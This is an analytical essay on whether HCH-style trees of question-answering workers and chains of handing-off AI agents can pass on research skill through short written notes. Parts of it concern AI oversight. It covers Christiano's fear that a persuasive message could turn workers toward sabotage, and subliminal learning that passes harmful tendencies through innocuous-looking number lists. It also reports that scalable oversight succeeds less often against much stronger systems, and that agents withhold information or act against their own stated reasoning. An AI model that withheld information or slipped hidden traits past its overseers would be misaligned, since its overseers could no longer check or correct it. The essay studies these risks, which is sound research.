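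Between September and November 2018 the players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours on them, in 288 turns of ten minutes. Most problems got little of that time, and 15 had chains of five people or fewer, or at most 50 minutes of work. Goldhaber and Evans thought that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem, so some chains probably failed only because nobody else joined. On another problem, the players came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer, but it still counted as unsolved.

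The notes also caused problems. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, leaving no time to add the notes that Ought's scheme relies on. Players began to cross out dead ends and label their entries so that others could skip them, and on one problem they spent several turns just tidying the notes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a small job that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

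The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours. Their program kept track of which digits a number contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. Every later player received that line with the rest of the code, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. To notice the mistake, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was hardly enough for that.

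The experiment doesn't show how efficient the relay was compared with one uninterrupted worker. Goldhaber and Evans first call it less efficient than working alone, but later say only that it was "probably" less efficient, because they had made no rigorous comparison. Their players were also new to the game and might have improved with practice. Goldhaber said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

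Players in Ought's relay could read the whole problem, but in Mosaic, the software Ought moved on to in 2019, workers saw only their own sub-question.

### What agents fail to tell one another

Developers now build systems in which one language-model agent splits up a task and writes instructions for others. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of such systems into 14 kinds, and other researchers have adopted its list.

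Withheld information and unasked questions are a small part of the failures reported in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). Agents went ahead without asking for clarification at a rate of 6.8 per cent and withheld relevant information at 0.8 per cent. Both belong to a group of failures between agents that totals 32.3 per cent. The largest in that group, at 13.2 per cent, is agents acting against their own stated reasoning, which has little to do with what they told each other. The paper presents these rates as its own system's, but they may be Cemri and colleagues' original figures.

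Other counts differ widely. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same list to conversations between small models and found withheld information in 18.5 per cent of them. After being trained to collaborate, the models ignored each other less and went ahead without clarification less often, but they still withheld information in 18.7 per cent of conversations. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found communication failures in 456 records of agents at work. An agent had relevant information and did not pass it on clearly in 29 of those records, while the agents had understood the task or its terms differently in 98.

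All these counts depend on a judge noticing from the conversation that something is missing. A judge can catch an agent that withheld a fact, but if the agent saw something important without realising that it was important, the judge may well not realise it either. The low rates for withheld information are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail to pass on what Collins called unrecognized knowledge.

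*AgentAsk* (2025) proposes a module that asks clarifying questions whenever one agent passes a message to another. This should help when the receiver can see that an instruction is ambiguous and somebody can answer the question. In Ought's scheme for human workers, a different person may answer each follow-up question, with only the first worker's notes to go on, so asking won't recover anything the notes left out.

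### Short briefs against full records

In June 2025, Anthropic described its own research system, whose agents rely on detailed written briefs. The same month, Cognition argued, based on its experience building a coding agent, that agents should share their full working records instead of messages. Several teams investigated this disagreement in controlled experiments in 2026.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted an agent while it was repairing faults in real software and had a second agent take over from the same files. They did this at 181 points in 75 tasks. The second agent received either the files alone or the files with one of three additions: the full record of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or notes under fixed headings. The first agent was always Qwen, and the second was Qwen, Gemma or Devstral. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the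 median number of events (actions and their results) in brackets.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| Files and full record | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| Files and free summary | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

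A successor with only the files had to find out again what its predecessor had tried, so any account of the earlier work saved effort, and the full record saved the most. The effect on success was smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma the improvement from notes could be due to chance. These success rates are also inflated for every method, because in 61 of the 181 cases the first agent had already repaired the fault and the successor only had to leave it alone. Where work remained, Qwen finished 23.6 per cent of tasks with the files alone and between 26 and 28 per cent with any of the three accounts.

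The drawback of the full record is its length. The successor's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the full record, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of notes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about an hour to read the longer prompt, so a worker with ten or fifteen minutes would have to use the notes.

The full record also worked best in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on 739 invented tasks that another model had begun, such as dealing with a customer's order. GPT-5.4 passed a task only if it met every one of the task's 8 to 17 requirements. It passed 57.9 per cent of the tasks with the full history, 52.1 per cent with structured notes and 42.8 per cent with a prose summary. With a piece of the most recent transcript, cut to the same length as the notes, it passed 44.7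 per cent. The comparison slightly disadvantages the summaries, because the researchers had to cut some of them short. On the tasks where the summaries were not cut and both formats drew on the same information, the structured notes still had a higher average score.

Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 failed more than 40 per cent of the tasks. When the researchers told it the correct state of each task directly, it passed 85.3 per cent. Most of those failures therefore occurred even though the text contained the necessary information. In one task, the notes recorded that the first agent had already changed the delivery address, but two of the six models that took over changed it again.

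### When the predecessor's record gets in the way

A successor doesn't always do better with more of the record. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model midway through software repairs. They used two pairs, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The successor always kept the edited files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the weaker model named first in each pair.

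| | Haiku, then Opus | Luna, then Sol | Opus, then Haiku | Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Switch, with full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Switch, with first model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Switch, with no record | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

A weaker model taking over from a stronger one did worst when it got no record of the earlier work, whereas a stronger model taking over from a weaker one did best without a record. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may become anchored to the weaker one's mistakes. The half-edited files seem to do some harm too, since neither stronger model did as well starting from them alone as it did when it did the whole task itself. For the Claude pair, discarding the earlier work and restarting with Opus would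 have been more successful and cheaper, at $0.90 a task against $1.61 with the full record.

Each model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so the smaller differences may be chance. The harm also depends on the kind of work. On difficult web searches, the stronger GPT model inherited the weaker one's full record and still closed 96 per cent of the performance gap between them. A record of pages already found is probably easier to use than a record of a mistaken theory about a bug.

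People may be harmed in the same way. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which people, one after another, improved their use of a tool and could pass on only limited information. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they experimented less.

### What one brief leaves out

KC and Budathoki give a shortened example of their structured notes. In it, the first agent has edited one file to change how the program handles an unusual kind of input, but a test of that input still fails. The note lists the file, the test and the failure, with a warning that the edit might have changed existing behaviour and a recommendation to look at the failing test, revise the edit and rerun the test.

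Suppose the agent first tried a fix in another function and undid it when two other tests failed. The files no longer contain that attempt. A successor who has only the note may well try the same fix and lose half an hour too.

The note also records what the agent changed but not why it made the change there. Perhaps the agent had printed the value at several points and seen where it became incorrect. A successor who doesn't know this may find the edit clumsy and move it somewhere it can't work.

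The successor also cannot tell how sure the agent was that it was working on the right part of the program. The agent may have been nearly certain, or it may have started there because the file came up first in a search. In the first case the successor should keep revising the edit, and in the second it should probably look elsewhere.

All of this would fit in three sentences: "Tried the calling function, broke two tests, undid it. The value is correct on entry and wrong after this branch. Fairly sure of the place, not of the fix." The difficulty is deciding what the next reader will need. The full form has headings for observed failures and remaining uncertainty, but whoever fills it in still has to choose what to put there. Other formats exclude such things on purpose. *After the Fix* (2026) includes one in its comparison, a summary of up to 350 words that covers accepted results and decisive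 actions but omits earlier failures.

Omissions like these seem to have mattered in some of KC and Budathoki's real cases. In one repair to Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, only the successor with the full record succeeded. In another, only the successor with structured notes did, and those notes had identified the bug, the relevant test and what was doubtful about the unfinished repair. In a repair to the testing tool pytest, the structured notes left the test results unclear. The successor given those notes failed, while those with the full record or a free summary succeeded. Each successor had only one attempt, so luck may explain some of these differences.

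### Summaries of summaries

Losses can build up over the many handovers in a long project. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied chains of eight agents in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. An attempt, or "life", scores from 0 to 5. A person who knows the rules can state them in 300 characters. Each of the six models averaged at least 4.6 with such a note and at most 2.21 without one.

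Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of agents that each played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. By its eighth life, a chain performed as well as the single agent did after 2.5 to 4 lives, depending on the model.

Two further arrangements show where the loss arose. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives. In the other it received only a 300-character note, but the agent that wrote the note could consult the complete record. If *M* is the average score of the single agent in the later lives, *F* the score with the full record, *C* the score with notes written from the record, and *R* the score in the ordinary chain, then

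*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where it lost most, the figures were

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Replacing the agent with a newcomer caused almost no loss, even though the record contained only what the agents had seen and done, without their reasoning. There is therefore no sign here that the agent had acquired a skill the record failed to capture. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total loss. That share was 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra but only 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The loss looks large because these are the ten worst worlds. Over all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 points.

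Liu's explanation is that some rules take several lives to work out. An agent sees a lamp change, can't tell what it means, and leaves it out of the note. The next agent sees another change that would have explained the first, but nobody can put the two together. The notes fit this account. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note kept it 89 per cent of the time, but when a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14 per cent of the time.

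Much as with the baker's warm bowl, each observation was easy to write down, but the agents failed to pass it on because they didn't know that it mattered. Better instructions for writing notes made little difference. When asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 on the ten worst worlds, against 1.65 with the ordinary request. Allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised the score to 3.83, apparently because there was room for observations that nobody had yet explained. The Moscow notebooks helped Checkhov in a similar way when he had to check which crystal he had left in Glasgow.

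The worlds are tiny and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in real work. Human players may lose less. Tessler and colleagues found in 2021 that chains of eight people playing unfamiliar video games, with two lives each and messages left for one another, improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But Liu's agents met a new version of the world in every life, so a note that only described a successful route was no use to the next player. Many of the worlds also took more than one life to understand. People could play the same worlds through a graphical interface, but Liu reports results only for models.

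## Whether HCH could carry research skill in text messages

The players in Ought's relay were strangers with different training, but the workers in HCH are all copies of one person, Hugh, so they don't have to teach each other any skill Hugh had at the start. If Hugh is an experienced laser builder, he can write "keep the lead short" to a copy, who will know how short and why.

Copying Hugh does not help with a skill he never had. People usually acquire such skills through long practice, but each node has only fifteen minutes. A weapons designer needed perhaps ten years to train fully. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 turns, and HCH would give each one to a new copy of Hugh with no memory of the other turns.

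In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader called cousin_it asked what an HCH tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day to think and could ask ten questions of the level below. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could also pass pointers, which are labels for data they have not read. He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day in the tree would look like, but nobody in the thread answered.

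They seem to disagree about what fluency does for a physicist. If it only makes a physicist faster, more workers can make up for its absence, as in the multiplication example. But a fluent physicist may also notice that two equations have the same form, which someone who struggles with each line would miss.

### Collins's five kinds of knowledge in a tree

Concealed knowledge nearly disappears in HCH, because copies of Hugh are not rivals. But if messages have to be short, workers will leave things out for lack of room, as happens in journals. And if the tree learns physics from published papers, it will lack whatever the authors held back, and no node can call them to ask.

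Mismatched salience is harder to judge. Hugh knows what he would find confusing, so he can write well for another copy of Hugh. But people who overlook the same things can't point them out to each other. The two breast-tissue laboratories could trace their problem to stirring only because they stirred differently. If copies of Hugh had worked in both laboratories, they would probably have stirred alike, agreed on the results and never learned that the stirring speed mattered.

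People in a text-only tree cannot pass on ostensive knowledge by physical demonstration, such as pressing a colleague's thumb into dough. A written demonstration is a good substitute when the work is done in symbols, since Hugh can show a copy how to simplify an equation by doing it on the page. But for work at a bench, the copy has to rely on what Hugh learned by touch before the tree began.

The tree has an unusual advantage with unrecognized knowledge. Ought proposes a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data that other workers can examine. They could compare thousands of successful attempts with failed ones and look for habits that made the difference. Ought warns that this may be as hard as the original problem, because each worker still sees only a small part of the record. Examining the record would also help little with laboratory work, where many habits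 never get recorded.

Copying Hugh helps most with uncognized knowledge. Every node has his English and his ability to spot a suspicious graph, though he could not write rules for either. But a node can use these abilities only on what it sees, and it has no time to develop new ones.

### Planning a measurement

Suppose Hugh is a good physicist who has never hung a crystal, and the tree has to plan a measurement like the one in Glasgow. The top node asks separate questions about the support, the vacuum and the laser. The worker who gets the question about the support looks up the theory and finds that the wire must not resonate with the crystal. If the crystal vibrates at *f* = 40,000 cycles a second and waves travel along the wire at *v* = 2,200 metres a second, the lengths to avoid are multiples of

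*v* / 2*f* = 2,200 / 80,000 = 0.0275 metres

or 27.5 millimetres. A length halfway between two of these is best, so the worker replies "41 millimetres".

Two levels up, another worker is listing the parts and lengthens the wire to 55 millimetres to give the clamp more room. The change looks harmless, but 55 is twice 27.5, so the wire will drain energy from the crystal. The reply was correct but left out the reason for choosing 41. Its sender didn't know that anyone would want to change the length, and the worker listing the parts had no reason to ask.

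HCH can deal with this mistake quite well once somebody notices it. Hugh can decide before the next run to always send the reason with a number, and every copy will then do so, which is easier than any laboratory changing the habits of all its correspondents.

Finding out which detail matters is harder. Suppose an experimenter outside the tree follows a corrected plan and measures a *Q* of about 10 million, when the crystal should reach 400 million. Ought allows for such reports by putting every new observation behind a pointer in the top question and running the whole tree again. The workers then list 20 possible faults. If only one of these faults is responsible, the experimenter can find it in five experiments, using logic but no feel for the apparatus. Each experiment changes half of the remaining possibilities at once, and whether the reading jumps shows which half contains the fault.

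Real apparatus often has more than one fault. Suppose a bad clamp causes nine times as much loss as a dirty thread. In units of 10⁻⁸, the losses are

0.25 (crystal) + 9 (clamp) + 1 (thread) = 10.25

which gives a *Q* of 9.8 million. The experimenter first changes ten things, including the thread but not the clamp. The loss falls to 9.25 and the reading rises by 11 per cent, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. The workers therefore clear all ten. They later find and fix the clamp, and *Q* rises to 80 million. The thread now causes four-fifths of the remaining loss, but the notes say that it makes no difference.

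Someone who had spent months with such an apparatus would probably distrust that note, having learned that one large fault can make changes to anything else seem to have no effect. If Hugh thought to ask, he could work this out from the formula, in which the losses add. But the copy of Hugh who decides what to try next has fifteen minutes and a note that reads "thread: no effect".

### Why anyone would want tiny messages

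The workers in this example could write as much as they had time for. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes a stricter version of the tree, in which no worker reads anything long or complicated. He fears that some sequence of messages, such as a clever argument for sabotage, might make a worker stop cooperating, which he calls an attack. Adding more workers would not protect against this, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade all of them. He therefore wants to keep messages simple enough for people to test in advance.

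By his estimate, a tester who thinks of a new message every 30 seconds can try about 200,000 a year, so ten testers would need 50 years to try 100 million messages chosen at random. But he suspects that testers who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often, which would cut the time to between five years and three weeks. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million messages contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰.

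These limits allow only very short messages. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ possible two-word messages and more than 10³⁰ eight-word messages. Real sentences are more predictable than random words, so a message could be somewhat longer, but not as long as a paragraph.

Christiano also works out when splitting a question makes it simpler. He defines the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*)

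where *μ*(*Q*) is the probability that Hugh would come up with *Q* if he chose questions at random by a certain procedure. Half the time, the procedure takes a random question and picks one of the *N* sub-questions that arise from it. A sub-question is then simpler than its parent as long as no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2*N*) of the probability of all the questions that could have led to it. For *N* = 16, the limit is 1/32, so each sub-question has to lose about five bits of information about its parent.

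He says this can't be the right definition and expects to find a better one. But if something like it is right, the argument for safety requires that workers mostly can't guess what their work is for. The worker who lengthened the wire made a mistake because they didn't know what their work was for.

### Translating a sentence that nobody sees whole

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposal, argues that small messages make some of Hugh's own abilities useless. He gives the example of translation in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* A translator can turn a French sentence into English without knowing how they do it. The ability is stored in the connections of the brain, and the translator can use it only by looking at the sentence, so it goes unused if each worker sees only a few words.

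Workers can fix some of these problems by asking questions. For example, the French word *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and a worker who gets only this word can ask whether the sentence is about food. But the worker has to know that the word is ambiguous, and Dai points out that people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice ambiguities.

Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to keep splitting tasks. He expects translation to get worse, to the point where the workers may know no French and can only recommend a dictionary. He calls such a worker an "impoverished overseer", a person who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough of these workers together could still reason about anything and could get particular skills from outside, including from human experts.

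Dai doubts this for two reasons. If the workers do only mechanical steps, he does not see what they add to ordinary machine learning. And learning from outside experts brings back the original dilemma, because small pieces leave out part of what the expert knows and large pieces may contain an attack. In the comments he asks whether the people in such a tree are "human transistors", running an algorithm that somebody could have programmed. Christiano answers that an algorithm far too slow to run directly could become competitive through training, and that a person can do more with a small message than hand-written code can. He calls Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection.

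Dai seems to be right about tiny messages. His objection is weaker if workers can read a page, since most sentences fit on one. But an experimental physicist may need to see a month of readings together, as a translator needs to see a whole sentence. Dai also argues that the same loss affects the ability to understand a request and decide how to split it. That ability matters more for research than translation does, because much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what to ask next.

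Some tasks that seem to depend on intuition can be split well into smaller ones. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives image recognition as an example. People can name many of the features they look for, so workers can check these one at a time. For translation, however, the FAQ reports Christiano's view that workers may have to rely on statistical regularities that nobody can break down further.

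### Questions that lose their meaning on the way down

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to splitting problems up even when messages can be long. He argues that a question written in English is only a stand-in for what the asker wants to know. In software companies, managers often explain a whole problem without dividing it, and programmers still build the wrong thing. A researcher who wants a formal definition of "knowledge" may likewise get one that fits the word but not her purpose.

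A common reply is that companies work badly because employees have conflicting interests, which copies of Hugh do not. Wentworth answers that he has worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. This is only an anecdote, and unlike those colleagues, copies of Hugh would at least understand words the same way. But if the Hugh at the top has spent the day working out what he wants a definition for, a new copy has only his description of that purpose.

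Wentworth also expects workers to favor persuasive answers when they decide which replies from below to pass up. After many levels, a well-argued mistake could reach the top even if everyone is honest. A hunch would be less likely to get there, because a worker who can't defend it can't make it convincing.

Someone watching the tree might also not notice that the people in it were asking the wrong questions, because noticing would require knowing the right ones. Wentworth concedes that people have the same difficulty with their own reasoning. The difficulty matters less where an experiment or a proof can show that the answer is wrong.

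### Ramanujan and the street of houses

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, also by Zhu, asks whether an HCH tree could match Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who worked by intuition. To supervise an AI system safely, HCH would have to know at least what the system knows, which is roughly what "epistemically dominate" means. Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. Zhu thinks step-by-step reasoning is good enough to check such results, but sees no reason to believe it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

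One of his examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Setting the two sums equal gives

*x*² = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

A tree could solve this by giving each of the 451 possible values of *n* to a different worker. The worker given 288 would find that 288 × 289 / 2 = 41,616, which is 204², so *n* = 288 and *x* = 204.

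Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that as soon as he heard the problem he knew that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. We can reconstruct why this works by rewriting the equation as

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1

This means that (2*n* + 1)/2*x* must be very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 is

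√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting it off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every other fraction, starting with 3/2, is a solution, and 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204.

Given enough time, HCH could probably find this method too, because equations of this kind were in textbooks long before Ramanujan. His most original work is a harder case, since no textbook contained it. A commenter on Zhu's post guessed that HCH would have to analyze an AI system that reasoned like Ramanujan and find out why its methods worked. This could take far more computation than running the system. HCH could instead reject any reasoning it failed to understand within a fixed amount of computation, but it would then reject a lot of good mathematics. Zhu notes that in 2012 researchers were still finding that passing remarks in Ramanujan's writings were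 deep results.

Zhu's FAQ gives the opposite case, that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones. It imagines that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. If a person with an IQ 20 points lower needs 100 times as long, three such steps lead to an IQ of 120 and

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years

The factor of 100 is a guess, and there may be ideas that some people would never have. The argument also imagines one person who remembers what she learned in the first million years, whereas copies of Hugh would have to pass all of it on in notes.

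The FAQ suggests that workers could split up the search for a new approach by looking at the features of a problem and asking whether they have solved anything similar. This is sensible advice for a mathematician with thirty years of solved problems to draw on, but a copy of Hugh who has solved nothing similar needs a list of problems that other people have solved.

### Asking earlier workers what they meant

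Pointers would help the worker with the parts list. In Ought's scheme, a pointer can stand for an earlier worker as well as for data, so a worker can ask follow-up questions of whoever did a calculation, without relying on a go-between like the ones in the laser study who had never built a laser. The worker with the parts list could ask, "Can I make the wire 55 millimetres?" and would get a useful answer from the worker who had just calculated which lengths to avoid.

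With human workers, somebody else would have to answer from the notes. But if the workers are language models, a computer can save everything one of them has read and written and restart it from there. This preserves much of what the notes would have left out, but it is no longer a way of keeping messages small. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages, so testers would have to consider whole conversations, even if each message is only two words long.

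Ought also considers letting workers look upwards at the questions that led to their own. The parts worker could then see what the wire was for. Ought thinks this could replace some communication if what workers have in their heads matters little compared with what is on the page. But the case studies are all about how much stays in people's heads. Christiano's argument for safety also depends on each sub-question losing information about its parent question, and looking upwards restores that information.

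### Simulated apprentices, shared memory and search

Hugh could also use the tree to imitate institutions that already work. According to Zhu's FAQ, HCH could do the intellectual work of an economy the size of the United States, because it can imitate one person thinking for a long time, and therefore teams, and teams of teams. The top node could pass a hard question unchanged to many simulated research groups instead of splitting it. The groups would try different approaches and criticise one another.

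Competing groups would probably catch many mistakes, but they would not obviously produce new skill. The argument that they would assumes that HCH can imitate one person thinking for a long time. A simulated apprentice with ten years of training would be 80,000 copies of Hugh, each reading notes from the previous one. The apprentice could therefore acquire the skill only if notes can convey it, in which case the apprenticeship is unnecessary.

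The notes could be much fuller than a human apprentice's. The FAQ describes a version called strong HCH, in which workers can write to one another directly and share a memory. It suggests that even if Hugh knew no calculus, his copies could build up enough knowledge there to design a rocket, much as ants maintain a colony that none of them understands. Zhu says he is unsure how this would work in detail. A worker could also read the complete transcript of earlier work. Having the transcript helped most agents in the handover experiments, though some strong models did better without a weaker model's record.

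Search is another way to do without the expert. The FAQ points out that HCH can play Go by trying every move, every reply to it, and so on. With about 250 possible moves at each turn and 150 turns, this means examining about 10³⁶⁰ games. An imaginary HCH of unlimited size could do this, but no real one could. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero examine only a tiny fraction of these possibilities, guided by a neural network that has learned from earlier searches which moves look promising.

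Search also needs a way to recognise success. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can check a formal proof or test a program. The tree that plans the crystal measurement can generate ideas for many clamps, but somebody at a bench has to test them to find out which one works.

### Training as a kind of apprenticeship

Distillation comes closest to giving a node years of practice. The model learns from the tree's answers without anybody stating a rule, much as the support agents became more fluent by following suggestions. When it becomes the worker in the next tree, it can already do things that the previous tree had to work out slowly. This is probably the best answer to cousin_it, because workers would start out fluent in calculus instead of having to become fluent within a day.

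Zhu's FAQ stresses that these trained models do not think like an HCH tree. They learn by imitating the tree's answers, but also by trying things and having the tree judge the results. A model could therefore become better than the tree at anything the tree can judge but not do.

But an apprentice works beside a master who already has the skill, while the model's teacher is a tree of people who may lack it. If those people can't tell a good clamp from a bad one, they can't reward the model for choosing the good one. The model would then have to get this feedback from experiments or from records of people who had the skill.

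Training a language model on text can pass on traits that putting the same text in its prompt does not. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. Putting the lists in a model's prompt did not have this effect, and the effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

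A simplified calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change *d*, and the matrix *J* describes how the model's output on some text responds to changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. A small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

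*s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is a small positive number. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

*s* · *d* = *η*|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

So the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about.

Copies of Hugh understand each other's short notes for a loosely similar reason, since they share everything the notes leave out. But a liking for owls is not a research skill, and the nearest thing to a skill in the study was a small image network's ability to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits, which it learned from another network's responses to random noise. Cloud and colleagues also found that harmful tendencies could pass between models through lists of numbers that would not have looked suspicious to someone who checked every one.

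### What the replies cost in checking

Most of these replies give up Christiano's small messages, and with them his way of testing messages before workers see them.

| Reply | Are the messages still small? | What becomes harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers to data, opened a little at a time | Yes | Little, but skills that need the whole view stay lost |
| Follow-up questions to a saved worker | No, because the conversation adds up | Testers must consider whole conversations |
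| Simulated research groups | Only if their notes are tiny | Persuasive mistakes can spread between groups |
| Shared memory or full transcripts | No, unless workers open only tiny parts | Testers can try almost none of the possible texts |
| Search | They can be | Everything depends on the test of success |
| Distillation | They can be, but the skill moves into the weights | Nobody can read the skill directly |

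Even short notes are far too long for Christiano's kind of testing. Liu's agents left each other notes of at most 300 characters. At about one bit per character, a common estimate for English, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, plausible notes of that length. Christiano was already uneasy at 10³⁰. His numbers are guesses, and larger messages may turn out to be safe for other reasons, but nobody could show they are safe by trying them all.

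With distillation, checkers have to examine a trained model instead of a message. Developers could use a chain of overseers, in which each system supervises a somewhat stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates how often this would succeed. In its numerical examples, the success rate was below 52 per cent when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and lower for stronger systems. In chess, where the Elo scale comes from, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 points out of 11.

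Zhu's FAQ describes a further safeguard, training the model to explain its actions in as much detail as its overseers want and auditing the explanations at random. It lists extracting such explanations among the main unsolved problems. An overseer might ask the model why it chose one clamp over another. If the model's skill is like the translator's, the honest answer may be that the clamp looked right.
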